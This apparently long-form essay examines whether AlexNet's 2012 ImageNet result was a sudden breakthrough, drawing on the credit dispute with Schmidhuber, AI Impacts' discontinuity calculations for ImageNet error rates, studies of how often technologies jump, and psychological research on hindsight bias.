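Hsu's history of the code begins with *cuda-convnet*, an earlier program that Krizhevsky had written and used on CIFAR-10. In 2011 Sutskever, who believed that neural networks would improve with more data, persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the program to use several graphics cards, then spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

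The AlexNet result, which people remember as one event, was the last of a long series of attempts. At five to six days per training run, one computer can complete 60 to 73 full runs in a year. Krizhevsky may have tried many more settings than that, because he could have stopped bad runs early and tested ideas on smaller networks.

The published code is good evidence of what the final program did but weaker evidence of how long the work took, since it is a single version. Hsu's account of a year of adjustments probably relies on the participants' memories, because he thanks Krizhevsky for clarifications and Hinton for reviewing the text. The public page of *cuda-convnet* fits his account in one respect. It lists training on several GPUs as a new feature of the successor Krizhevsky released in July 2014, so the program he had shared until then apparently lacked the multi-GPU extension he made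 for AlexNet.

### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber has argued for years that AlexNet gets credit that belongs to earlier work. In his 2013 timeline he described the ImageNet winner as a variant of the type of network his laboratory used. In the 2021 interview he called it "similar" to DanNet, which had won four contests before it, and said the only really important task at the time was to speed up the training of known networks with graphics chips. His page on the breast cancer contest is dated 2012, but in an update from September 2022 he adds that DanNet was the first artificial neural network to win a medical imaging contest. The name DanNet was also added later. The papers from 2010 to 2012 use plain descriptions such as "deep neural network", and a name that matches AlexNet's makes the earlier system look more like a rival product than it did then.

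By January 2026, Schmidhuber's claims extended well beyond image recognition. The blogger akmaier reports in *Five Months in Munich* that Schmidhuber traces several of today's main AI designs, including the transformer behind current chatbots, to his laboratory's work in 1991. akmaier accepts that the ideas correspond but adds in the subtitle that one should not erase "the decades that made it scale". LeCun has been blunter, and Wikipedia's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* quotes him as replying that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve". That reply is about Schmidhuber's claims in general and does not help establish the facts about AlexNet.

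In the most relevant reply, Hsu acknowledges DanNet's wins as a milestone but writes that they were on smaller datasets and did not move the field of computer vision. He is largely right about their effect on the field. One of the main vision conferences accepted *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* in 2012, before the ImageNet result, but the field did not change its methods because of it. Even the press coverage came late. In The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions* (2012), the interviewer mentions that The New York Times had just reported the group's 2011 win over a human expert. That report came in late November 2012, more than a month after AlexNet's result. Hsu's point about smaller datasets is weaker, given the 938,679 Chinese characters. Neither Schmidhuber nor Hinton, who reviewed Hsu's text, is a neutral witness.

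Much of the disagreement comes from counting two kinds of precursor together. A precursor in ingredients is an earlier use of some part of the system, such as the neocognitron or von der Malsburg's rectified units. It shows that the part was not new, but it may have performed badly or done something else entirely. Only a precursor in performance, an earlier system that achieved a comparable result on a comparable task, is evidence that the breakthrough was not sudden.

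The Swiss networks already had nearly all of AlexNet's ingredients, except rectified units and dropout. They also performed well on characters, traffic signs and small photographs, but none of the earlier systems described here came close to AlexNet's result on large photographs in a thousand categories. So Schmidhuber is right that his group combined the parts first, but AlexNet's makers are also right that their ImageNet result was far better than any earlier one.

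His laboratory had GTX 580 cards in January 2011, and ImageNet had been public since 2009. If speed was all that mattered, as he argues, his group could have tried the Toronto team's approach more than a year before that team did. The record does not show whether his group's networks would have succeeded at that size without dropout, and only an experiment that leaves out one part at a time can settle that.

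### Which parts of the single moment survive

Li's claim that the three elements "converged for the first time" in AlexNet is true only if big data means a large collection of everyday photographs such as ImageNet, which she mentioned in the same remark. By February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues had already trained deep convolutional networks on graphics chips with nearly a million labelled images.

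The record also narrows the dates when each input was ready. The Swiss contest wins show that convolutional networks with tanh neurons could beat other methods. This favours dating the method to 1989 or 1998 rather than 2012, though the wins do not prove that such networks would have won on ImageNet. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285. At that ratio, AlexNet might have trained in about two weeks on the older kind of card, if it had fitted into the memory, which was already tight on the newer kind. The hardware was therefore ready in 2010 or slightly earlier, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. The hardware and the data did arrive within about a year of each other, but the method had been available for at least a decade.

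AlexNet succeeded about two years after the later of the two. Krizhevsky spent roughly one of those years making adjustments. No one in the group had seriously attempted ImageNet until Sutskever talked him into it, so part of the delay was because nobody had decided to try.

The idea of an AlexNet moment holds up best as a description of a change among vision researchers. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and that almost all did afterwards. The contest helped cause this change because every team had the same images on the same dates and nobody could tune a system to the hidden answers. The Swiss group had shown much of what its networks could do by February 2012, but on tests that most vision researchers did not regard as their own.

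## Measuring the jump and how rare such jumps are

The Toronto team built AlexNet mostly from existing parts, but such a system can still perform far better than anything before it. To judge how sudden the improvement was, we have to compare it with earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to do this by calculating how many years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the new result. The group has applied the method to image recognition and dozens of other trends in the history of technology, so its work also gives some idea of how rare large jumps are.

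### Turning a jump into years

The calculation begins with a measure, such as the length of the longest bridge, and the best known value at each date. The researcher then decides what shape the earlier trend had, usually a straight line or an exponential curve (growth by a constant percentage), and works out its average yearly rate. Dividing the new improvement by this rate gives the years of progress it represents. Some of those years really did pass after the previous record, so the researcher subtracts them at the end:

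discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / yearly rate − years since the previous value.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five of those years had already passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example. From 1826 to 1929, the longest span of any suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

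Because the measure subtracts expected progress, catching up to the trend does not count as a jump. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in one day, the discontinuity is zero, although people at the time would call the change sudden.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if its size is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if one of its researchers judged the new value to be a clear break with a well-established trend. This extra test is needed because in a short or noisy record, a new value can be far from the best-guess line without being very surprising.

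The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses the Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it came around 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along a steeper curve, one that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

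### AlexNet in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the method to the ImageNet contest. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the best top-5 error was 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent in 2012. At the 2010–2011 rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement in 2012 would have taken 9.4 / 2.4 = 3.9 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity is 2.9 years.

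A percentage point may not represent the same progress everywhere on the scale, though. Going from 50 percent error to 49 is presumably easier than going from 2 percent to 1, which eliminates half the remaining mistakes. AI Impacts therefore also tried two other scales. On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional cuts count as equal progress, so halving the error always counts the same. The second scale is the reciprocal, 1 divided by the error, which is the number of images a system processes per mistake. That number rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10.

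| Scale | Progress 2010–2011 | Progress 2011–2012 | Years of earlier progress | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These results match the published ones, which AI Impacts rounds to three, four and six years. AlexNet was ahead of the trend on every scale, but always by less than the ten years that would make it a substantial discontinuity.

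Many accounts instead give AlexNet's error as 15.3 percent. Both figures are correct, because the Toronto team submitted more than one entry. ImageNet's official 2012 results list an error of 16.4 percent for an entry that used only the training images supplied for the contest, and 15.3 percent for one that also used images from a larger ImageNet release of autumn 2011. The next team's error was 26.2 percent, so AlexNet's was 37 percent lower by the first figure and 42 percent lower by the second. The 16.4 figure is better for comparison with earlier winners, because the 15.3 partly reflects extra data. Using 15.3 would increase the three discontinuities to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, all still under ten.

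### A trend made from two points

The contest was only two years old when AlexNet entered it, so the earlier trend consists of just two results. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The method needs at least two points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so we can't tell from these data whether the line is wrong.

A small change in the 2011 result would have changed the answer a great deal. If that year's winner had improved half as much, to 27.0 percent, AlexNet would have been 7.8 years ahead on the plain error rate, 10.5 on the logarithmic scale and 14.2 on the reciprocal. It would then have counted as a substantial discontinuity on the last two.

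The 2011 result also depended on very few people. Russakovsky and colleagues list eleven teams in 2010 but only four in 2011, and the 2010 winner, led by the company NEC, was not among the four. The 2011 winner was the previous year's runner-up, from Xerox's European research centre, which had cut its error from 33.6 to 25.8 percent, or 7.8 points, in a year. If we take that team's pace as the trend, AlexNet was only two or three months ahead of it. But in 2012 the best entry apart from AlexNet did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, which suggests that the older methods had stalled, and if we take that as the trend, the jump is much larger.

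Two other possible sources of error matter less. One is sampling, since a lucky choice of test images could make a system look better than it is. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated this effect by repeatedly scoring each system on random draws from the test images. Their 99.9 percent interval for AlexNet runs from 16.0 to 16.8 percent, and the runner-up's from 25.7 to 26.7, so luck cannot explain the gap between them.

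The organisers also changed the test. In 2011 they replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", in which it is hard to say where the object is, and they changed more in 2012. They argue that the results remain comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. We can check this because Krizhevsky and colleagues also report results on the 2010 test images in the AlexNet paper. On these images, the best earlier methods had errors of 28.2 and 25.7 percent, and AlexNet had 17.0 percent. If we date the three results to 2010, 2011 and 2012, the discontinuities are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years. These are a little smaller than before, but the changes to the test clearly did not create the jump.

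On the plain error rate, AlexNet could not have met the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity even if it had made no errors. To be ten years ahead after one year, a system must make eleven years of progress. At 2.4 points a year that is 26.4 points, but the error in 2011 was only 25.8 percent. To meet the threshold on the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would have needed an error of 9.7 percent, and on the reciprocal scale 13.3 percent. A fixed number of years is a high bar in any field that is already improving fast, which lends some support to critics who say that such measures smooth away real jumps. For AlexNet, the number of years is therefore more informative than the fact that it falls below ten.

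### A jump or a change of rate

If 2012 was an isolated jump, progress should have returned to its old rate afterwards, whereas if the rate itself changed, the following years should have looked much like 2012. The table gives the winners' errors, with those up to 2014 taken from Russakovsky and colleagues and the last two from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
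|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.3 in two years | 37% in two years |

The error fell by nearly twice as many percentage points in 2012 as in any other year. As a share of the previous year's error, however, AlexNet's 36 percent reduction that year was slightly smaller than the average annual reduction of 39 percent between 2011 and 2015.

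The old rate did not return on any of the scales. Three more years at the earlier pace would have lowered the error from AlexNet's 16.4 percent to about 9 percent on the plain scale, 13 percent on the logarithmic scale and 14 percent on the reciprocal scale. The 2015 winner had an error of 3.57 percent. The contest results therefore fit a lasting change of rate better than a single leap, although there seems to have been a leap as well on the plain scale.

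Korzekwa distinguishes using such data to describe how progress happened from using it to simulate what a forecaster at the time would have predicted. The figures of three to six years simulate a forecast, because they use only results from before AlexNet. The finding that the rate changed is a description of what happened. Nobody could have known it in 2012, and treating it as something people could have seen then would be hindsight bias.

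It is also unclear how much of the faster progress came from the new method and how much from having more people work on the problem. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 teams with 123 entries in 2014. With more teams, the winning entry is likely to be better even if the average entry isn't. AlexNet attracted many of these people, so it may have sped up progress partly by drawing attention to the contest.

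The choice of years can hide the pattern. The table of winners in *Introduction to Computer Vision* leaves out 2011 and 2013. In its figures for 2010, 2012 and 2014 (28.2, 16.4 and 6.7 percent), the error falls by 42 percent in the two years up to AlexNet and by 59 percent in the two years after it, so 2012 does not look special. A table that stopped in 2012 would make that year look special.

The size and date of the largest gain depend on which of the contest's tasks is measured. From 2011, a second task also required systems to draw a box around the object they named. The winning error was 42.5 percent in 2011, 34.2 percent for AlexNet in 2012, 30.0 percent in 2013 and 25.3 percent in 2014. AlexNet cut the error by 20 percent, the largest of the three reductions but much smaller than its reduction on naming alone. The task had run only once before AlexNet, with two entrants, so the method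 cannot measure a discontinuity here. In a third task, finding every object in a picture, the winning score nearly doubled between 2013 and 2014, two years after AlexNet, though the organisers had also enlarged the training set.

The closest comparison outside the contest is CIFAR-10, where the lowest error fell slowly for about a year and then steeply with the Swiss result of February 2012. This pattern is much like ImageNet's, but the steep drop came several months earlier. On handwritten digits, where the error was already below half a percent, the Swiss group's 2010 network reduced the record error by only a tenth.

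A longer series of comparable results would tell us more than any of these. PASCAL VOC had held yearly contests since 2005, but it used too few categories and images for its scores to directly extend the ImageNet series backwards. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes a rougher approach and compares programs with people. Five untrained people tried the ImageNet task, and their median error was 19 percent. Programs took at least 14 years to reach that level, counting from LeCun's network of 1998 to AlexNet, but only three more to pass a trained person, whose error was 5.1 percent. This again suggests that progress was slow before 2012 and fast afterwards. However, nobody measured the 1998 network on ImageNet, so we know how long the slow period lasted but not what happened during it. The human standard is also weak because it is based on only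 five friends and colleagues.

### How common large jumps are

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives, book production and chess programs. Its counts of trends, events and discontinuities are easy to confuse, because one trend can have several discontinuities and one event can cause discontinuities in several trends.

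| | Ten years or more | A hundred years or more | A hundred years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large robust discontinuities. Grace lists them as the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

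AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have progressed abruptly, so its results don't show that about a third of all technologies make such a jump. It collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and the question site Quora, offering a reward, and searching for pictures of graphs with a sudden rise. It then studied those for which it could find data. AI Impacts acknowledges this selection on the outcome and calls its figures "a loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. A smaller error in the other direction is that the researchers looked at only a short period for some trends and may have missed jumps outside it.

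The figure of 32 percent also covers a trend's whole recorded history, sometimes thousands of years, while a forecaster usually wants to know about the next few years or the next new result. Grace gives more useful numbers for that. A trend had on average 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year. Such discontinuities made up 1.4 percent of new data points but accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in the trends. These averages come from the same selected trends and are probably too high for technology in general.

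Large jumps were also much more common in product features than in product performance. AI Impacts defines features as attributes such as the size of a ship, and performance as measures close to the purpose of the whole effort, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. It found at least one large discontinuity in 11 of 16 feature trends, but in none of the six performance trends. One reason may be that people can greatly improve a single feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with roughly one mile for the previous record the group knew of, but it was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time but not worth building. Top-5 error is closer to a measure of performance, so the overall figure of 32 percent may be especially misleading for it.

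The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is the most useful of the ten for understanding AlexNet. The aeroplane crossed about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner, a discontinuity of more than a century. But aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years. They could not enter the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, and by then they were far faster than ships. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. Likewise, AlexNet may have added several years of earlier progress in neural networks to the ImageNet record at once.

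Discontinuities and lasting changes in the rate of progress tended to occur together. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method itself produces part of the connection, because the first results of a faster period will lie above a line extended from the slower one.

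Only two of the trends concern AI, image recognition and chess, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, with one noticeable jump in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet was also about four years ahead on the logarithmic scale. Few people outside computer chess remember the 2008 result, so much of AlexNet's fame must come from something other than the size of its jump, such as the faster progress that followed or how many other tasks the same method could be used for.

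### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

To estimate how often technologies jump, a researcher needs a list of technologies compiled for another purpose. Nuño Sempere, who had earlier studied ship sizes for AI Impacts, took 50 entries from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and decided whether its progress had been discontinuous. In his judgement, 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 percent of the sample. He then assumed that closer investigation would confirm a third of these as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

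In an online reply, a member of the AI Impacts team explained why 32 percent and 24 percent are not rival answers to one question. AI Impacts had narrowed down its cases in several stages:

1. From all technologies, it took those that somebody had suggested as possibly discontinuous.
2. After some quick research, it kept the strong candidates.
3. It collected data on these and kept those with more than ten years of unexpected progress.
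4. Among these, it picked out the discontinuities that were very large and did not depend much on the method.

AI Impacts' 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that turned out to have a large robust discontinuity. Sempere's 24 percent is roughly the share of all technologies that would count as strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives about 8 percent, the same as his own estimate. But his estimate assumes that a third of the big cases would survive, which is nearly the same as AI Impacts' 32 percent, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

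The overlap between the two studies offers a better test of that assumption. AI Impacts had used data to investigate eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. That is 38 percent, or 43 percent if we leave out the possible medium one, so a third looks about right.

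But eight cases are very few. Sempere pointed out that if the true rate were 32 percent, finding two discontinuities among the eight would be about as likely as finding three. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for three out of eight runs from 9 to 76 percent, so it rules out hardly any rate a reader might have believed beforehand. The eight cases also show that more than half of the technologies that look discontinuous to an informed reader may not look that way once somebody collects the data.

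Sempere's ratings rest on short verbal judgements. For aviation, *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) records a big discontinuity with the Wright brothers, "who were more analytical and capable than any before them". This describes the inventors but gives no measure of performance. AI Impacts reached different answers for aviation depending on what it measured. The speed of crossing the Atlantic had its large jump in 1919, but the record for the fastest aircraft had only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year one in 1956. So whether aviation gets a "yes" depends on the measure, which Sempere's rating doesn't specify.

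Sempere recognised that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many of them, and he suggested averaging the judgements of several people. He defended his approach by arguing that requiring good data leaves out real jumps. Book prices fell sharply after the invention of the printing press, for instance, but AI Impacts does not count this as a robust discontinuity, because the records are poor and a similar fall had apparently followed the switch from parchment to paper. A verbal method can include jumps in poorly recorded fields that a numerical method would tend to miss, but it can also count inventions as jumps because they are famous.

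The Wikipedia list also has a survivorship problem, because technologies that failed early seldom get a history page. If jumps help a technology survive and become well known, the list will include too many technologies that had them. It is still much better than a list of suggested jumps, because its editors had no reason to favour technologies that progressed abruptly.

It is also unclear what should count as one technology. The AI Impacts researcher observed that some of Sempere's entries are very broad, such as robotics, and others narrow, such as condoms. A broad field contains many separate lines of progress, so it could easily include a jump somewhere even if jumps on any single line are rare. Sempere rechecked his data and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of both the broad entries and the narrower ones. He found medium discontinuities in 29 percent of the broad entries and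 10 percent of the narrower ones, which fits the objection better. The distinction matters for AI because a jump somewhere in the whole field is much more likely than a jump on one test such as ImageNet.

Sempere rounded his estimate of the chance that a technology has a big discontinuity to about 10 percent. To estimate how soon one might come, he took the technologies that had one and left out printing because its history is much longer. The first big discontinuity came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. He converted this to a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that has a big discontinuity.

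For AI, he raised the 10 percent to 30 percent and the yearly chance to 2 percent, and wrote that he had not done this in any principled way. Two thirds of the 30 percent therefore comes from his views about AI, and counting past technologies cannot show whether those views are right.

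## Checking what people expected beforehand

AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet contest, yet people who were there describe it as a shock. The size of the jump doesn't tell us what experts expected, because people can be surprised by a modest jump or expect a large one. Accounts of the years before 2012 are also a problem, because most witnesses gave them after they knew the result. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing a result changes what people think they or others could have expected.

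### One war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different outcome had occurred, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. The table gives the average answers of the English-speaking students, 20 per group.

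| Outcome of the war | Rating by students who read no ending | Rating by students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171 percent. All the groups had read the same passage, and the four endings were incompatible, so their probabilities cannot total more than 100 percent.

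Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed improbable. But only 2.1 percent of the students who read an ending rated it as certain.

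Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those who read no ending. A historian who searches the years before 2012 for early signs of AlexNet is in the same position as the students who read of a British victory.

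In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher on average. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Neither figure is reliably lower than the original 10.8. The third experiment most closely resembles what historians do when they judge what people at the time should have seen.

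### Remembering one's own forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied forecasts people had really made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Two weeks to several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to write down the same probabilities again. Students who had forgotten were to give the figures they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

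For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, a result that could easily be due to chance. So people may revise their memories less when an event doesn't happen, perhaps because they hardly notice its absence.

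Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical remembered probability for each original one:

remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original, for events believed to have happened;

remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original, for events believed not to have happened.

On these lines, a student who had given an event a 40 percent chance would remember having given it about 69 percent if it happened and 32 percent if it did not. These figures are rough because some points on the lines come from very few answers.

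The students had met some big surprises. They believed that 16 percent of the events they had given a 5 percent chance had happened. But they remembered giving almost none of the events that occurred a probability below 30 percent, so they had forgotten almost all the big surprises. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence observes that intelligence analysts, too, rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events.

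It is sensible to change one's mind after learning how things turned out, but this does not make the earlier judgment wrong. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that contains an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50 percent. The fifth ball is blue. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of blue on the next draw is now (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57 percent, but 50 percent was still the right answer before the fifth draw. Likewise, AlexNet gave people good reason to expect more from large neural networks after 2012, but this does not mean that they should have expected as much in 2011.

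### How large the bias is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found that average answers with and without knowledge of the outcome differed by 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39). The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers vary.

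The results are closer than they look, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the two groups are the same size. If answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.39 means a person who knows the outcome will rate it higher than a person who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call the effect small and estimate that it would change the decisions of 7 to 27 percent of people, even in the conditions that favour it most.

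Both teams found especially large effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like the history of AI.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce the findings of Fischhoff's original experiment. One succeeded in 2021 with 890 people and d = 0.60, and two failed, in 2024 and 2025. The failures count for less if the studies were small, since a small study can easily miss an effect of 0.39. The team that succeeded also repeated a related 1977 study, with 608 people, and found that knowing an outcome affected people's judgements about the future as well (d = 0.40), according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. This matters because people use convergence stories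 to make forecasts.

A bias of this size is too small to explain away every claim that AlexNet was likely. Fischhoff's students roughly doubled the odds, so a reader could make a crude correction by halving them. Someone who now feels that the result had a 60 percent chance (odds of 1.5 to 1) would lower that to 43 percent (0.75 to 1). Nobody has tested this correction on the history of technology, and it works only if the estimate was sensible apart from hindsight.

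### Why a good explanation strengthens the bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the situation had to end as it did ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome ("I knew it would happen").

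We need different evidence to check each of these. If a researcher says she expected AlexNet to win, an email from 2011 could confirm or refute her claim. But the email would not show whether the win was inevitable, which depends on what caused it. To judge whether she could have foreseen the win, we need to know what information she had. Hsu's remark that the time was ripe for AlexNet is a claim of inevitability, so memories of what people expected cannot settle it.

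According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias is stronger when the story is better. A surprising outcome can produce an especially strong bias, but only if people then find an explanation for it. AlexNet fits this pattern. Its result astonished many vision researchers, and the convergence story then gave them three simple causes. People who learn the result and the explanation together may never find the result surprising.

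Vivid presentation can also increase hindsight bias. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people who saw a computer animation of a road accident showed more than twice as much hindsight bias as people who saw text and a diagram. A chart of three lines that meet in 2012 might make the result look more certain than a written account would, although this is a guess.

People can also misremember when they became confident. In another experiment, people watched events unfold and repeatedly estimated how likely a certain ending was. Afterwards they remembered the pattern of their growing confidence quite well but placed each increase too early. The events took less than a minute, so the finding is weak evidence about memories of a whole career. Still, when researchers recall the year they became sure that neural networks would work, the true date may well be later.

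### What reduces it

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling people to ignore what they know does little to reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs recommend a method called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how outcomes that did not happen could have happened. In one study, some physicians had to give a reason for each of several possible diagnoses after learning which one was correct. They showed less hindsight bias than physicians who were not asked to do this, but they still showed some.

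The method can backfire if people try to think of too many alternatives. Thinking of ten is hard, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three. Imagining a different outcome may also make the actual result seem more inevitable if it singles out one satisfying cause, as in "Without ImageNet, AlexNet would have failed."

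If Sutskever had failed to talk Krizhevsky into building AlexNet, the best ImageNet entry of 2012 would have had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous winner's 25.8. Li was already wondering whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms, and a third disappointing year would have seemed to prove it. Or Krizhevsky might have built his network but failed to stop it memorising the training images, so that it won by only two or three percentage points. Vision researchers could then have treated neural networks as one more useful tool and kept their old methods. Neither alternative requires different chips, data or published methods.

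Across the studies that Guilbault and colleagues pooled, attempts to reduce hindsight bias did not lead to smaller effects. Roese and Vohs, who wrote later, still call considering the opposite consistently effective. Both may be right, since an average over different remedies can hide one that works. Even if it works, considering the opposite is likely to reduce the bias rather than eliminate it.

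Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no such relation. Roese and Vohs suggest that experts show less bias when they get frequent, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do. Researchers who try to predict AI breakthroughs get much less feedback of this kind.

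### Records and memories from before AlexNet

Evidence about expectations in 2012 is most useful if somebody recorded it before the result. The table separates what people wrote, counted or priced at the time from what they recalled later.

| Evidence | Recorded at the time | Recalled later |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's reception in 2009 | A place in a poster session | Li's disappointment |
| The contest in 2010 and 2011 | Error of 28.2%, then 25.8%; eleven teams, then four | Li's fear that she had lost her bet |
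| Interest in CUDA | Downloads peaked in 2009 and fell for three years | Board members' worries |
| Standing of neural networks | No deep learning entries in the first two contests | Lee's impression of a lecture in 2008 |
| Confidence in neural networks | The Swiss group's paper of January 2011 | Hinton's advice to buy Nvidia cards |

Li submitted the ImageNet paper to a leading vision conference in 2009. The reviewers accepted it as a poster, a printed summary to present to passing attendees. Li calls this "anticlimactic" in her memoir, which Lee quotes in Understanding AI. Large conferences give most accepted papers a poster, so the decision shows that the organisers did not consider ImageNet exceptional, but it is weak evidence that they doubted it.

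The contest results confirm Li's memory that the 2011 winner improved only a little on the 2010 winner. Her memoir goes further and describes true progress over the two years as "all but absent". Yet the Xerox team that won in 2011 had cut its own error by 7.8 points in a year. Someone who saw that figure in 2011 could have been quite hopeful, but AlexNet's result makes it easy to remember the earlier contests as showing little progress.

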